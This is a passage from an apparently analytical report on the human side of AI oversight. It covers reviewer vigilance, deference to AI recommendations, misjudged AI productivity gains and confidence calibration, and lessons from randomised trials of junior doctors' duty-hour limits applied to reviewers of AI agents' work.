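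### When checking less is reasonable

A reviewer can also stop checking because it is no longer worth the effort. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research on what it costs an organisation to keep people vigilant. As a system's errors become rarer, checking takes the same effort but the outputs are almost always correct, and the pay needed to keep reviewers checking consistently rises sharply.

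Suppose that the engineer values the effort of a careful reading at $5, and that her only reward is a bonus for each fault she finds. If one pull request in five contains a fault and she finds them all, a bonus of $25 covers her effort. If only one in 50 does, the bonus has to be $250. If it stays at $25, she loses by reading carefully and may stop doing so. To an observer, this would look just like habituation. But sleep would make no difference, and she could start reading carefully again tomorrow if the bonus went up.

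The researchers conclude that it may be rational for managers to delay better AI, accept its occasional failures without human review, or even choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Choosing the less reliable system makes sense only if the extra errors people catch with it outweigh the extra errors it makes. In the earlier example of 100 pull requests, the engineer let four faults through with the worse agent and three with the better one, so the better agent was still the right choice even though she had become less vigilant.

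To be justified, trust also has to adjust when the machine's accuracy changes. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed data from 80 people who judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. After each answer, an automated aid gave its own, and participants could change theirs. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half.

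When the aid disagreed with them, participants tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. These changes were small, roughly ten percentage points in the improving group and 15 in the worsening group, although the aid's accuracy had changed by 50 points. The difference between the groups was clear, but neither trend was statistically significant on its own. Participants' stated trust in the aid did not change reliably in either group.

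People may therefore adjust to a change in a machine without reporting any change in trust, and they may adjust too little. Holland and colleagues suspect that feedback would help. Their participants had little at stake, and the images they judged had 51 squares of one colour and 49 of the other, so it was hard to tell when the aid was wrong. A code reviewer would learn more from a fault that brought down a server. But if an agent's faults take months to appear, she could keep trusting it as much as before for some time after an update has made it worse.

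### Deference from the first verdict

People sometimes defer to AI before they have had time to tire or to get used to it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark. Each teacher saw work with either four correct parts, which deserved an 8, or one, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was always wrong. The researchers also chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI system.

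When the mark was too low, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.38 points away from the fair mark, while those who thought it came from AI ended up 1.58 points away, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too high, the label made no clear difference.

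Teachers in both groups left much of the error in place. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been three points out, and even those who thought a colleague had given the mark removed only about half of that error on average. Much of the problem was therefore a tendency to stay close to the existing mark, and the AI label added a little to it. An organisation that showed its reviewers a colleague's verdict first, instead of a machine's, would still have most of the problem.

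The effect of the AI label on teachers is better established than the reason for it. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted harsh marks from AI because the label made the grader seem more competent. But they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI, whether the mark was harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying that choice.

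Fatigue cannot easily explain that effect, because the researchers assigned the labels at random and tired teachers should have been about equally common in both groups. Habituation during the experiment is also unlikely, since each teacher corrected only one such mark. Goulas and colleagues did not test what tiredness would add. They note that in real grading it might make teachers rely more on AI or judge more independently, and the Berlin experiment makes the second possibility somewhat more plausible.

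Real graders seldom have a list of correct answers. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, studied a less clear-cut task, in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals submitted to MIT Solve, a competition for ventures with a social purpose. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), lists 72 experts and 156 community screeners. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw both the recommendation and a written rationale for it.

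The evaluators made 3,002 decisions, or about 13 each. Those who had AI recommendations were 19% more likely to decide as the AI advised, especially when it advised rejection. Experts also assessed the proposals in depth, so the researchers could identify good ones that the AI had wrongly recommended rejecting. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, says in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that evaluators who saw only the recommendation overrode it in about 80% of these cases, while those who also read the rationale did so in 40%.

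That is a large difference between people who did the same job under the same conditions, apart from a paragraph of text. Evaluators who were not given the rationale often recognised these errors. Many of those who were given it apparently accepted a persuasive explanation instead of examining the proposal themselves. Fatigue might have made all the groups more or less deferential, but it would not explain the gap between them.

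In the 2025 version of the paper, both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone, so following the AI more often was not in itself a mistake. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that a revised version found that recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not, mainly because evaluators rejected more good proposals. An employer who blamed these rejections on tiredness and shortened the evaluators' shifts would not fix the cause. Removing the rationale, or showing it only after evaluators had reached their own verdict, would be more promising.

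## How well rested people judge their own work with AI

Fatigue can only worsen self-assessments that are informative when people are rested. In Sundelin and colleagues' experiment, they were barely informative even then, since rested participants did little better than chance at judging whether their scores were in the top or bottom half. None of the participants worked with AI. An AI's answer might help people notice their own mistakes, but they also have to judge how good the AI is, because the result partly depends on it.

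### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known evidence is about speed and comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

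The developers had forecast that AI would cut their task time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

These times came from the developers' own logs, so their records of single tasks contradicted their overall impression of how AI had affected their work. They judged single tasks much better than that overall effect. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. They also rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions rather than accepting whatever it wrote.

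A slowdown of 19% would have been hard to notice, because each developer did only about 15 tasks and never did the same one both with and without AI. If a developer did eight tasks with AI and eight without, and the standard deviation of the times equaled their average, the two averages would differ by more than a third about half the time even if AI made no difference. But noise alone should have pushed some developers' estimates up and others' down. The average estimate stayed close to the forecast, so the developers had probably mostly kept their original belief throughout the trial.

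The slowdown found in the first trial has probably ended. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial, and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, but the true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to join rather than work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Models have improved since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older Claude model.

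A developer who says today that AI makes her faster is therefore probably right, but she may still be wrong about how much. The follow-up did not again compare the speedup developers believed they got with the speedup measured. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, most of whom presumably knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The only study METR knows of that compared believed and measured gains in the same people on the same scale is its own trial of 16 developers.

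Some evidence suggests that developers can tell where AI will help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), reanalysed the second experiment and found a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The missing developers and tasks affect these figures too.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a much larger group with simpler work. It describes three experiments with 2,691 people on tasks such as adding 27 and 56. People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. They predicted their unaided times well (99 seconds, against an actual 94), so almost all of the error was in their estimate of how long the task would take with AI. They expected an AI-assisted task to take 43 seconds, but writing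 the prompt alone took 49. The predictions and the measured times came from different people, so the experiment shows the average error but not how wrong any one person was. An engineer who made the same error about an AI review assistant might agree to a longer queue than she has time to read.

### Logic problems with ChatGPT

A reviewer also has to judge whether her verdicts are right, and her speed is little guide to that. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT beside the problems on the screen. (The paper is better known by its later title, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*.) Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem, then choose an answer and rate their confidence in it.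 This was a kind of review, because they had to decide whether to accept ChatGPT's output.

Participants using AI solved 13.0 of 20 problems on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier study of people without AI. But they thought they had solved 16.5, which was slightly less accurate than the 16.0 they had predicted before starting.

They also overrated ChatGPT. Afterwards they guessed that it would solve 17.7 of the problems on its own, but it averaged 13.7. 59% said they had relied on it heavily, often pasting in the question and taking the answer. When asked about their own score, many may have given their opinion of ChatGPT instead. If so, learning that ChatGPT gets about a third of these problems wrong might help them more than practising judging themselves.

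The second study had a comparison group of its own, and Fernandes and colleagues promised extra pay for accurate estimates:

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 245 | 207 |
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated number solved | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Confidence in correct answers (0–100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 83 | 73 |
| Resolution (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.62 | 0.61 |

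In the second study, AI raised people's scores by 3.6 points and their estimates of those scores by 3.5, so they overestimated themselves by almost the same amount with AI as without it. The first study had suggested that AI roughly doubled this bias, but its comparison group came from an older experiment by other researchers. The second study is the better guide, and it gives no reason to think that AI made overconfidence worse. AI users may even have been better calibrated on single answers. If we read the confidence scale as percentages, they were overconfident by about 18 points, and people without AI by about 27. That reading is uncertain because participants rated their confidence from "unsure" to "certain" and were not asked for a probability.

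In both studies, people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (correlations of 0.21 and 0.20). In the second study, their resolution was also slightly worse. Differences in technical knowledge account for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Participants also rated their own knowledge, so a tendency to overrate oneself could inflate both ratings and produce the correlation even if technical knowledge doesn't cause overestimation. Confidence in using AI in practice had no clear relationship with overestimation. The results are a poor basis for keeping experts away from review, but they suggest that a course on how language models work may not fix overconfidence.

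### How much resolution there is to lose

The last row of the table matters most to a reviewer deciding which verdicts to recheck. Suppose a reviewer with a resolution of 0.62 gets two-thirds of her verdicts right and rechecks the fifth she is least sure of. If her confidence ratings follow bell curves, she will recheck about 28% of her errors, compared with 20% if she chose a fifth of her verdicts at random.

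That leaves little room for fatigue to make self-assessment worse. Participants in Smith and colleagues' sonar experiment lost about a fifth of their margin over guessing after a night awake. The same proportional loss would take the ChatGPT users from 0.62 to about 0.60, a change few experiments could detect and no employer would notice. For work as hard as these logic problems, an employer would have good reason to check verdicts independently even if every reviewer slept well.

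People who have worked with AI do not always overestimate their own performance. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six items. Every group underestimated its scores on average, by 0.93 items in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group that had an AI assistant and no further help. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The difficulty of the test could be one reason for the underestimation, since people who do badly on a test tend to overestimate their scores and people who do well tend to underestimate them.

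Resolution in that experiment averaged 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it, and the difference was again not significant. But the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a large loss. Resolution can be calculated only for people who got some items right and some wrong, which left 82 people in one group and 74 in the other. The true difference could plausibly range from a loss of 0.14 with AI to a gain of 0.04. A loss of 0.14 would be more than half of the margin over guessing, and much larger than the effect of the night awake in the sonar experiment.

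### Ease as a sign of success

A reviewer can't observe her own accuracy, so she has to infer it from clues, such as how easily the work went. If she followed an argument without stopping, she tends to feel that she understood it and that it was sound. This inference is often sensible, because people usually make more mistakes on material they struggle with.

AI can produce work that is easy to read whether or not it is correct. Suppose that an engineer reviews 100 changes from colleagues, 20 of them faulty. People who are hurried or confused often write messy code, so 15 of the 20 faulty changes are hard to read, compared with 16 of the 80 sound ones. If she slows down whenever the code is hard to read, she will closely study 31 changes, including 15 of the faulty ones. Now suppose that an agent submits 100 changes, again with 20 faulty, but only one in five is hard to read among both the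 faulty and the sound changes. If she reviews them the same way, she will closely study 20 changes, including only four of the faulty ones. The review is easier and she may feel more confident, but she has read 16 faulty changes only quickly.

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) calls this mechanism "metacognitive laziness". Instant, fluent answers remove the signals of difficulty that normally make people stop and check, and novices are especially likely to accept such answers. An experienced code reviewer may have other cues to check, such as a missing test or a function she knows has caused trouble before.

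The experiments on time partly fit the idea. In one experiment by Yu, Cheng and colleagues, people required to use AI rated the work as less effortful than people required to work without it (1.74 against 2.36 on a seven-point scale), although they were hardly any faster. They could easily have mistaken the lower effort for a saving in time. In another of the experiments, people assigned to start with AI were afterwards more inclined to believe that it was quicker, and chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% among those who had started without it. Some of the developers METR studied also found work with AI less effortful, and screen recordings showed them spending less of their time writing code and more of it prompting, waiting and reading the AI's output.

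Ease cannot have caused the developers' belief, since they held it before they began. At most, ease sustained it. The results on resolution are harder to explain by ease. If fluent text hid the difference between right and wrong answers, confidence should have been less informative with ChatGPT than without it, but in the second study by Fernandes and colleagues it was not. Perhaps the problems were so hard that ease was a poor clue even without AI. The mechanism is plausible, but no result here shows that it makes reviewers worse at picking out their own errors.

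Fatigue might have the opposite effect. It makes most work feel harder, so a tired reviewer who judges by how easy the work feels should become less confident. This could cancel some of the false assurance she gets from well-written text and improve her calibration by accident. But if sound and faulty outputs both feel harder, her lower confidence won't help her find the faulty ones. She may also be less willing to test a claim, and so depend more on how smoothly it reads.

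None of the experiments with ChatGPT or coding tools compared tired people with rested ones, so none measured the combined effect of fatigue and fluent AI text. The sonar experiment comes closest. Its participants became more confident in their false alarms, which does not suggest that the two effects cancel out. But the sonar software only drew circles on an image, and a tired engineer has much more to be convinced by when an agent explains in good English why its command is safe.

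## What limits on doctors' working hours achieved

An outside limit on reviewers' working hours is worth having only if it improves their work, whether or not tired reviewers can judge themselves. Junior doctors are the best-studied case, because regulators capped their hours and researchers then tested the caps in randomised trials. In the United States, new doctors train in hospitals for several years as residents, and first-year residents are called interns. Their shifts often used to last 30 hours.

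Americans began to worry about these shifts in 1984, after a young patient, Libby Zion, died in a New York hospital where residents had treated her. According to *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, the published plan for one of the later trials, the public found it obvious that such hours would cause fatigue and that fatigue would cause harmful errors. That reasoning doesn't assume that doctors misjudge their own fitness to work, since a resident who knows she is too tired still can't go home at 3 a.m. if nobody can replace her.

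New York State was the first to regulate hours across all specialties. In 2003 the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which oversees residency programmes, set national rules. Residents could work up to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, and up to 24 hours at a stretch, plus up to six more for certain duties. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected that this still allowed 30-hour shifts and some 88-hour weeks, with no fines for hospitals that broke the rules. In 2011 the ACGME limited interns to 16 hours at a stretch but left more senior residents on long shifts. In 2017 it dropped the 16-hour limit, and interns could again work for 24 to 28 hours at a stretch.

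### A fourth intern in Boston

The case for the 16-hour limit rested largely on a trial at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which ran from July 2002 to June 2003. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two schedules in two intensive care units. On the traditional schedule, three interns each stayed overnight every third night and were scheduled for about 80 hours a week, with up to 34 hours at a stretch. The hospital added a fourth intern for the new schedule, which split the long shift between a day intern and a night intern so that nobody was scheduled for more than about 16 hours at a time or 63 hours a week.

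Each intern worked in both units, on a different schedule in each, with the pairing of schedule and unit chosen at random. Physicians followed the interns day and night and recorded suspected errors. Two other physicians then classified each suspected error without knowing which schedule the intern had been working. They counted an error as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so.

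Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the new, shorter one, a drop of 26%. Reports often describe the same difference as 36% more errors on the traditional schedule. In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Weekly Work Hours on Sleep and Attentional Failures*, Lockley, Cronin and colleagues (2004) studied 20 interns for three weeks on each schedule. On the new schedule, the interns worked nearly 20 fewer hours a week, slept nearly an hour more a day and had fewer lapses of attention.

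The size of the benefit is less certain than the published p-value, below 0.001, suggests. It seems the p-value was calculated as if the error rate on the new schedule were known exactly, although that rate is based on only 91 errors. If we allow for chance in both rates, the traditional schedule led to between 6% and 75% more errors. The most quoted result, that interns made 5.6 times as many serious diagnostic errors on the traditional schedule, is based on 24 errors on that schedule and three on the new one. The true ratio could plausibly be from less than two to almost 19. The physicians who recorded the errors also knew which schedule each intern was working, and may have watched the tired interns more closely.

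The trial was too small to show whether the new schedule reduced harm to patients. Interns caused 20.9 preventable injuries per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 16.5 on the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among all staff in the two units, the rates were 38.6 and 38.5.

### Two trials of longer shifts

The next two large trials tested whether hospitals could safely relax the 16-hour limit, which was by then in force. In the FIRST trial, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues randomly assigned 117 surgical residency programmes to keep the standard rules or to follow flexible ones without limits on shift length (*National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training*, 2016). Both groups kept the 80-hour week. Among 138,691 patients, 9.1% died or had a serious complication under flexible rules and 9.0% under standard rules. The ACGME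 dropped the 16-hour limit in 2017.

The second trial, iCOMPARE, did the same with 63 internal-medicine programmes in 2015 and 2016. Its main results appeared two years after the reversal, although people sometimes cite it as a reason for that decision. Between the year before the trial and the trial year, the share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones.

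Both were non-inferiority trials, in which researchers decide beforehand on a margin, the amount by which the new arrangement could be worse and still be acceptable. The new arrangement passes only if the data make a worsening that large unlikely. In an ordinary trial, by contrast, researchers look for a difference between two groups, and they may find none because the trial was too small.

The margin in iCOMPARE was one percentage point. The death rate fell by 0.4 points less under flexible rules than under standard rules, with an upper confidence limit of 0.93 points, so flexible rules passed. The best estimate is 40 additional deaths per 10,000 patients, though up to 93 is plausible. The gap could also be due to chance, and flexible rules might have no effect on deaths or slightly reduce them. The trial therefore showed that flexible rules probably do not add as many as 100 deaths per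 10,000 patients, which is much weaker than showing that they are as safe as a 16-hour limit.

Whether that is reassuring depends on the margin. Hopkins, in *iCOMPARE, what value does it add to resident duty-hour discussions?*, calculates that a one-point rise in mortality would have meant 2,646 additional deaths among the trial's patients. He argues that longer shifts should have been accepted only if they were shown to be better, since earlier research suggested they were dangerous. Suppose a company lets its code reviewers work ten hours a day instead of eight, and they miss an estimated one more fault in every hundred, with an upper limit of 2.5. The longer day passes if the company has set the margin at three faults per hundred, but fails if it has set it at two.

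Failing a non-inferiority test does not prove that a group did worse. In iCOMPARE's sleep study, residents took a short test of vigilance, and the researchers could not rule out a decline in the flexible group as large as their margin. JournalFeed's *Resident Schedule Perfection?* misreads this result when it describes the group as "inferior". Flexible programmes also failed to meet the margin for readmissions within 30 days and for long hospital stays.

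A new arrangement is also more likely to pass if the two groups hardly differ in practice. The flexible rules allowed long shifts but did not require them. Hopkins points out that residents in both groups of iCOMPARE worked about the same number of hours and that few programmes made much use of 28-hour shifts. The trial is still a fair test of the policy, since a hospital that is free to use long shifts may use few of them, but it is a poor test of how a 28-hour shift affects the person working it. Long, in *do longer shifts affect residents sleep or patient safety*, notes that long shifts were associated with fatigue and lower alertness in both groups.

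### Shorter shifts and more errors

ROSTERS, a trial in six US paediatric intensive care units, used a method similar to the Boston trial's but got the opposite result. Each unit spent eight months on its usual schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, and eight months on day and night shifts of at most 16 hours, in random order (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*). The trial covered 7,099 admissions and 38,821 patient-days, and observers spent 72,102 hours watching the residents.

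Residents made 79.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the long shifts and 97.1 on the short ones, an increase of 23%. After adjustment for differences between units and periods, the increase was 53% (confidence interval 37% to 72%). As in Boston, the observers knew which schedule was in force. But the researchers had expected shorter shifts to reduce errors, so their expectations are unlikely to have produced this result.

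Results varied widely across the six units. On short shifts, the adjusted error rate was almost six times as high in one unit and about a quarter as high in another. It rose in two more units and did not clearly change in the remaining two. The average is therefore a poor guide to what another hospital should expect, and its narrow confidence interval gives a false sense of precision.

The two trials are similar enough to compare directly:

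| Change on the shorter shifts | Boston, 2004 | ROSTERS, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | Nearly 20 fewer | 6.5 fewer |
| Hours slept per week | About 6 more | 3.8 more |
| Handovers | More | More |
| Patients per doctor | About the same | 8.8 instead of 6.7 |
| Serious errors by those doctors, before adjustment | 26% fewer | 23% more |

### Little extra sleep

Limiting hours can reduce fatigue only if people sleep more as a result, and often they sleep little more. In iCOMPARE, interns averaged 7.03 hours of sleep a night in the standard programmes and 6.85 in the flexible ones, as JournalFeed reports. That difference of about 11 minutes is unlikely to change how many patients die. After the 2003 rules, a group of American paediatric residents did not sleep significantly more or work significantly less, according to *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance,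 and education*.

This explains much of the null result in iCOMPARE, but it can't explain the result in ROSTERS, where residents slept about half an hour more a night on short shifts. That average understates the change, because sleep on the long-shift schedule was very uneven. Residents slept less than four hours in 25% of 24-hour periods on long shifts, compared with 9% on short shifts. They also did better on tests of attention on short shifts. Landrigan and colleagues conclude that greater fatigue is an unlikely reason for the additional errors. This is the most important result in the medical trials for anyone planning to limit reviewers' hours, because the doctors made more errors on short shifts even though they slept more and were more attentive.

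### More handovers

When shifts are shorter, doctors hand over patients more often, and information can get lost. An intern who admitted a patient at noon may know that the patient reacted badly to a drug years ago, but the intern who takes over at nine knows only what she has heard or can find in the notes.

The Boston researchers foresaw this problem, so they scheduled an hour's overlap in the evening and designed a computerised handover template. The interns never fully adopted it and often handed over poorly. Some night interns didn't know important details about patients the day intern had admitted, and described those patients badly on the morning round. Serious errors still fell. In ROSTERS, handovers increased in all six units, but errors clearly rose in only three and fell in one. Landrigan and colleagues also found no obvious link between a unit's handover procedure and its results.

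Handovers probably caused some errors in both trials. They are a weak explanation for the difference between the trials, because they increased in both.

### The same work in fewer hours

Workload is the better explanation. In Boston, adding a fourth intern kept the number of patients per doctor about the same. In ROSTERS, each resident on duty had 31% more patients when shifts were short. Residents worked about a tenth less and the units had slightly more patients. Together, these changes would account for little more than half of that increase. The rest presumably came from how each unit drew up its rota.

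Consistent with this explanation, errors rose in the three units where residents already had the most patients and fell in the one where they had the fewest. Charles Czeisler, a sleep researcher who helped lead the trial, says in a Brigham and Women's Hospital account, *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, that before the schedule changed, residents had four or five patients each at one site and ten at another. He thinks increasing a load of ten by a quarter brings a unit to "a breaking point".

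The statistical evidence for this is poor. Adjusting for the number of patients per resident changed the estimated effect of short shifts from more errors to 46% fewer. But that result depended on how the researchers entered workload into the calculation. Sorting workloads into four groups gave 26% fewer errors with short shifts, while sorting them into three gave 32% more. The researchers had only one average workload for each unit on each schedule, or 12 figures in all, and workload and schedule changed at the same time. No calculation can reliably separate two causes on so little information, and Landrigan and colleagues themselves call the finding exploratory.

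Errors among all staff in the units rose from 131.5 to 181.3 per 1,000 patient-days. Excluding residents, the rate for nurses, senior doctors and everyone else rose from about 53 to 84, a steeper increase than among the residents. Busier residents may have left more for other people to do or sort out. Observers may also have found a larger share of the errors during those months, in which case part of the increase among residents would not be real either.

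Despite these doubts, it is still reasonable to believe that workload did harm. The Boston trial kept workload from rising and errors fell, and in ROSTERS the units with the heaviest workloads did worst. Reforms can easily run into this problem. In Israel, a pilot scheme that began in 2023 shortened residents' shifts to between 19 and 21 hours in some hospitals. Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025) write in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* that some of these hospitals reportedly went back to 24-hour shifts because they had too few doctors and too little money.

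### Colleagues who catch errors

The trials also measured different outcomes. Boston and ROSTERS counted errors, while iCOMPARE counted deaths and FIRST counted deaths and serious complications. Many errors never lead to either, because nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors check a resident's decisions. Interns on the traditional schedule in Boston made 176 serious errors. Colleagues stopped 91 of them before they reached the patient, another 58 reached the patient without visible harm, and 27 caused an injury.

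Those 27 injuries occurred in 385 admissions, or about seven per 100. Suppose one injury in 20 is fatal, so that 0.35 of every 100 patients die from interns' errors. If a shorter shift prevents 26% of those deaths, mortality falls by about 0.09 percentage points. The margin in iCOMPARE was 11 times as large. A limit could therefore have the full effect found in the Boston trial, and a trial like iCOMPARE would still be unlikely to detect it.

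This is a reason to take error counts seriously even when the number of deaths doesn't change. But fewer errors do not guarantee fewer injuries, since the errors that a limit prevents may be the ones colleagues would have caught. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* also warns against treating potential errors as harm to patients.

The review by Daitch and colleagues of 108 studies published up to January 2024 doesn't resolve the disagreement. Across 25 studies of mortality, the odds of death were about 11% lower after shifts became shorter. Most of these studies compared patients before and after a change in the rules, and hospital care was improving over the same years for other reasons. When Daitch and colleagues left out studies lasting more than five years, the benefit disappeared outside surgery. In the randomised trials alone, deaths differed by about 2%, which was not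 significant. The reviewers rated seven of the eight randomised trials and 95% of the observational studies at high risk of bias.

*Formal guidelines from an expert panel* reports that one of those trials, by Parshuram and colleagues, compared shifts of 12, 16 and 24 hours in intensive care and found no difference in adverse events, residents' well-being or continuity of care. The evidence on the doctors' own safety is more consistent. Daitch and colleagues cite a study in which first-year residents had 24% fewer car crashes and over 40% fewer injuries from needles and other sharp instruments after the 2011 rules. The study was not a randomised trial, but a benefit is easier to see in car crashes than in patients' deaths because few other people are in a position to stop a tired doctor from crashing.

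### Doctors' own sense of their fitness

The large trials all compared one imposed schedule with another, so they don't show whether either is better than letting doctors stop when they think they should. On every schedule, the hospital decided when residents started and stopped. Even the "flexible" rules in FIRST and iCOMPARE gave the flexibility to programme directors, and a resident who felt unfit at hour 20 was no freer to leave than before.

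A few smaller studies have looked at what doctors notice about their own fatigue. Persico and colleagues tested emergency physicians after 14-hour night shifts and after 24-hour shifts. According to Daitch and colleagues, the physicians' cognitive performance had changed after 24 hours but not after 14, and neither result correlated significantly with how tired they said they felt. This fits the laboratory results on sleepiness, but the physicians rated their fatigue, not their work. The lack of a significant correlation in one study is also weak evidence that no relationship exists.

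Other results suggest that doctors have some insight into their own fatigue. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* describes a survey by Gander and colleagues in which physicians who had exceeded their own idea of a safe limit on consecutive hours were more likely to report having made errors. In an earlier survey that the Boston researchers cite, 41% of junior doctors named fatigue as a cause of their most serious mistake. Both surveys depend on memory, and doctors who remember a bad error may decide afterwards that they had been working too long. But if the answers are roughly right, at least some doctors kept working because the job required it, not because they felt fine.

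The 4,330 residents in FIRST also answered questions about fatigue. Those under flexible rules were no more likely than the others to say that fatigue affected safety. They complained less about the rules' effect on continuity of care, but more about the effect on their lives outside the hospital. Since complications were about equally common in both groups, their view of safety may well have been accurate. The trial didn't compare each resident's performance with her own opinion of it, so it doesn't show whether individual residents knew when they were unfit to work.

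### From hospital wards to review queues

The engineer who approves an agent's commands at 4 a.m. and then works through Friday is in much the same position as a resident on a long shift. The Boston trial gives some reason to relieve her, because doctors made fewer errors when nobody worked through a day and a night. The trials offer little guidance on how long an ordinary review shift should be. Their short shifts lasted up to 16 hours, longer than most reviewers ever work, so the results don't show whether six hours of reading is safer than eight. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education* describes a British study in which doctors made fewer errors on a 48-hour week than on a 56-hour one. But a doctor's week includes walking, talking and examining people, so it is a poor model for a week of reading code.

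Handovers should matter less in most review work. A chatbot's answer usually comes with the question that prompted it, and a pull request contains the changes and normally a reason for them. If the engineer goes home with ten requests unread, a colleague can start on them in the morning without knowing anything about her day. Shortening reviewers' shifts is therefore less likely to lose information than shortening doctors' shifts, as long as each shift ends between items.

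Handing over an agent's repair of a broken server is more like handing over a patient. Whoever takes over has to know which servers the agent has restarted, what failed, and which command the previous engineer refused and why. A written log can supply some of this, but the template in Boston shows that people may not use a handover tool even when they have one.

The problem of compressed workload applies fully to reviewers. Suppose each reviewer on a team handles 32 pull requests in an eight-hour day, which allows 15 minutes for each. If the company cuts the day to six hours without reducing the queue, each request gets just over 11 minutes. The reviewers will be fresher at the end of the day but will have read everything faster. To keep 15 minutes for each request, the company needs a third more reviewing time from other people, the same proportion by which the Boston hospital increased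 its interns. If it can't pay for that, it has to send fewer items to review or let some wait. A rater with a fixed timer on each answer is partly protected because a shorter day means fewer answers, but she loses that protection if her employer shortens the timer to make up for the lost output.

Reviewers also tend to have less help catching their mistakes than residents do. In Boston, colleagues stopped about half of the interns' serious errors before they reached a patient. Some companies test code automatically after a person has approved it, but when the engineer allows an agent to delete a folder, the folder is gone a second later. Changes in her judgement will therefore affect results more directly than changes in a resident's. Serious damage may still be too rare to reveal those changes, as deaths were in iCOMPARE, so a company that tries shorter shifts should compare how many faults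 its reviewers miss and how many items each has to read.

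## Limits on hours and workload in transport and inspection

The medical trials all tested duty-hour limits, rules that cap how long someone may work or set how long they must rest. The two other ways to limit fatigue are a workload cap, which limits how many items someone may examine in a period, and a duty to declare unfitness, which leaves workers to judge whether they are fit to work. Truck drivers, airline pilots, airport screeners and people who read smear tests work under different combinations of the three.

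### Truck drivers and the electronic log

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* lists the US limits for drivers carrying goods. After ten consecutive hours off duty, a driver may drive for up to 11 hours, but not beyond the 14th hour after coming on duty. Ordinary breaks during the day don't extend the 14-hour limit. The driver must take a 30-minute break from driving after eight hours of it, and must stop driving after 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 in eight.

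These rules count work and time off, but not sleep. A driver who spends her ten hours off awake with a sick child has still complied with them. The limits are also the same at four in the morning as at noon.

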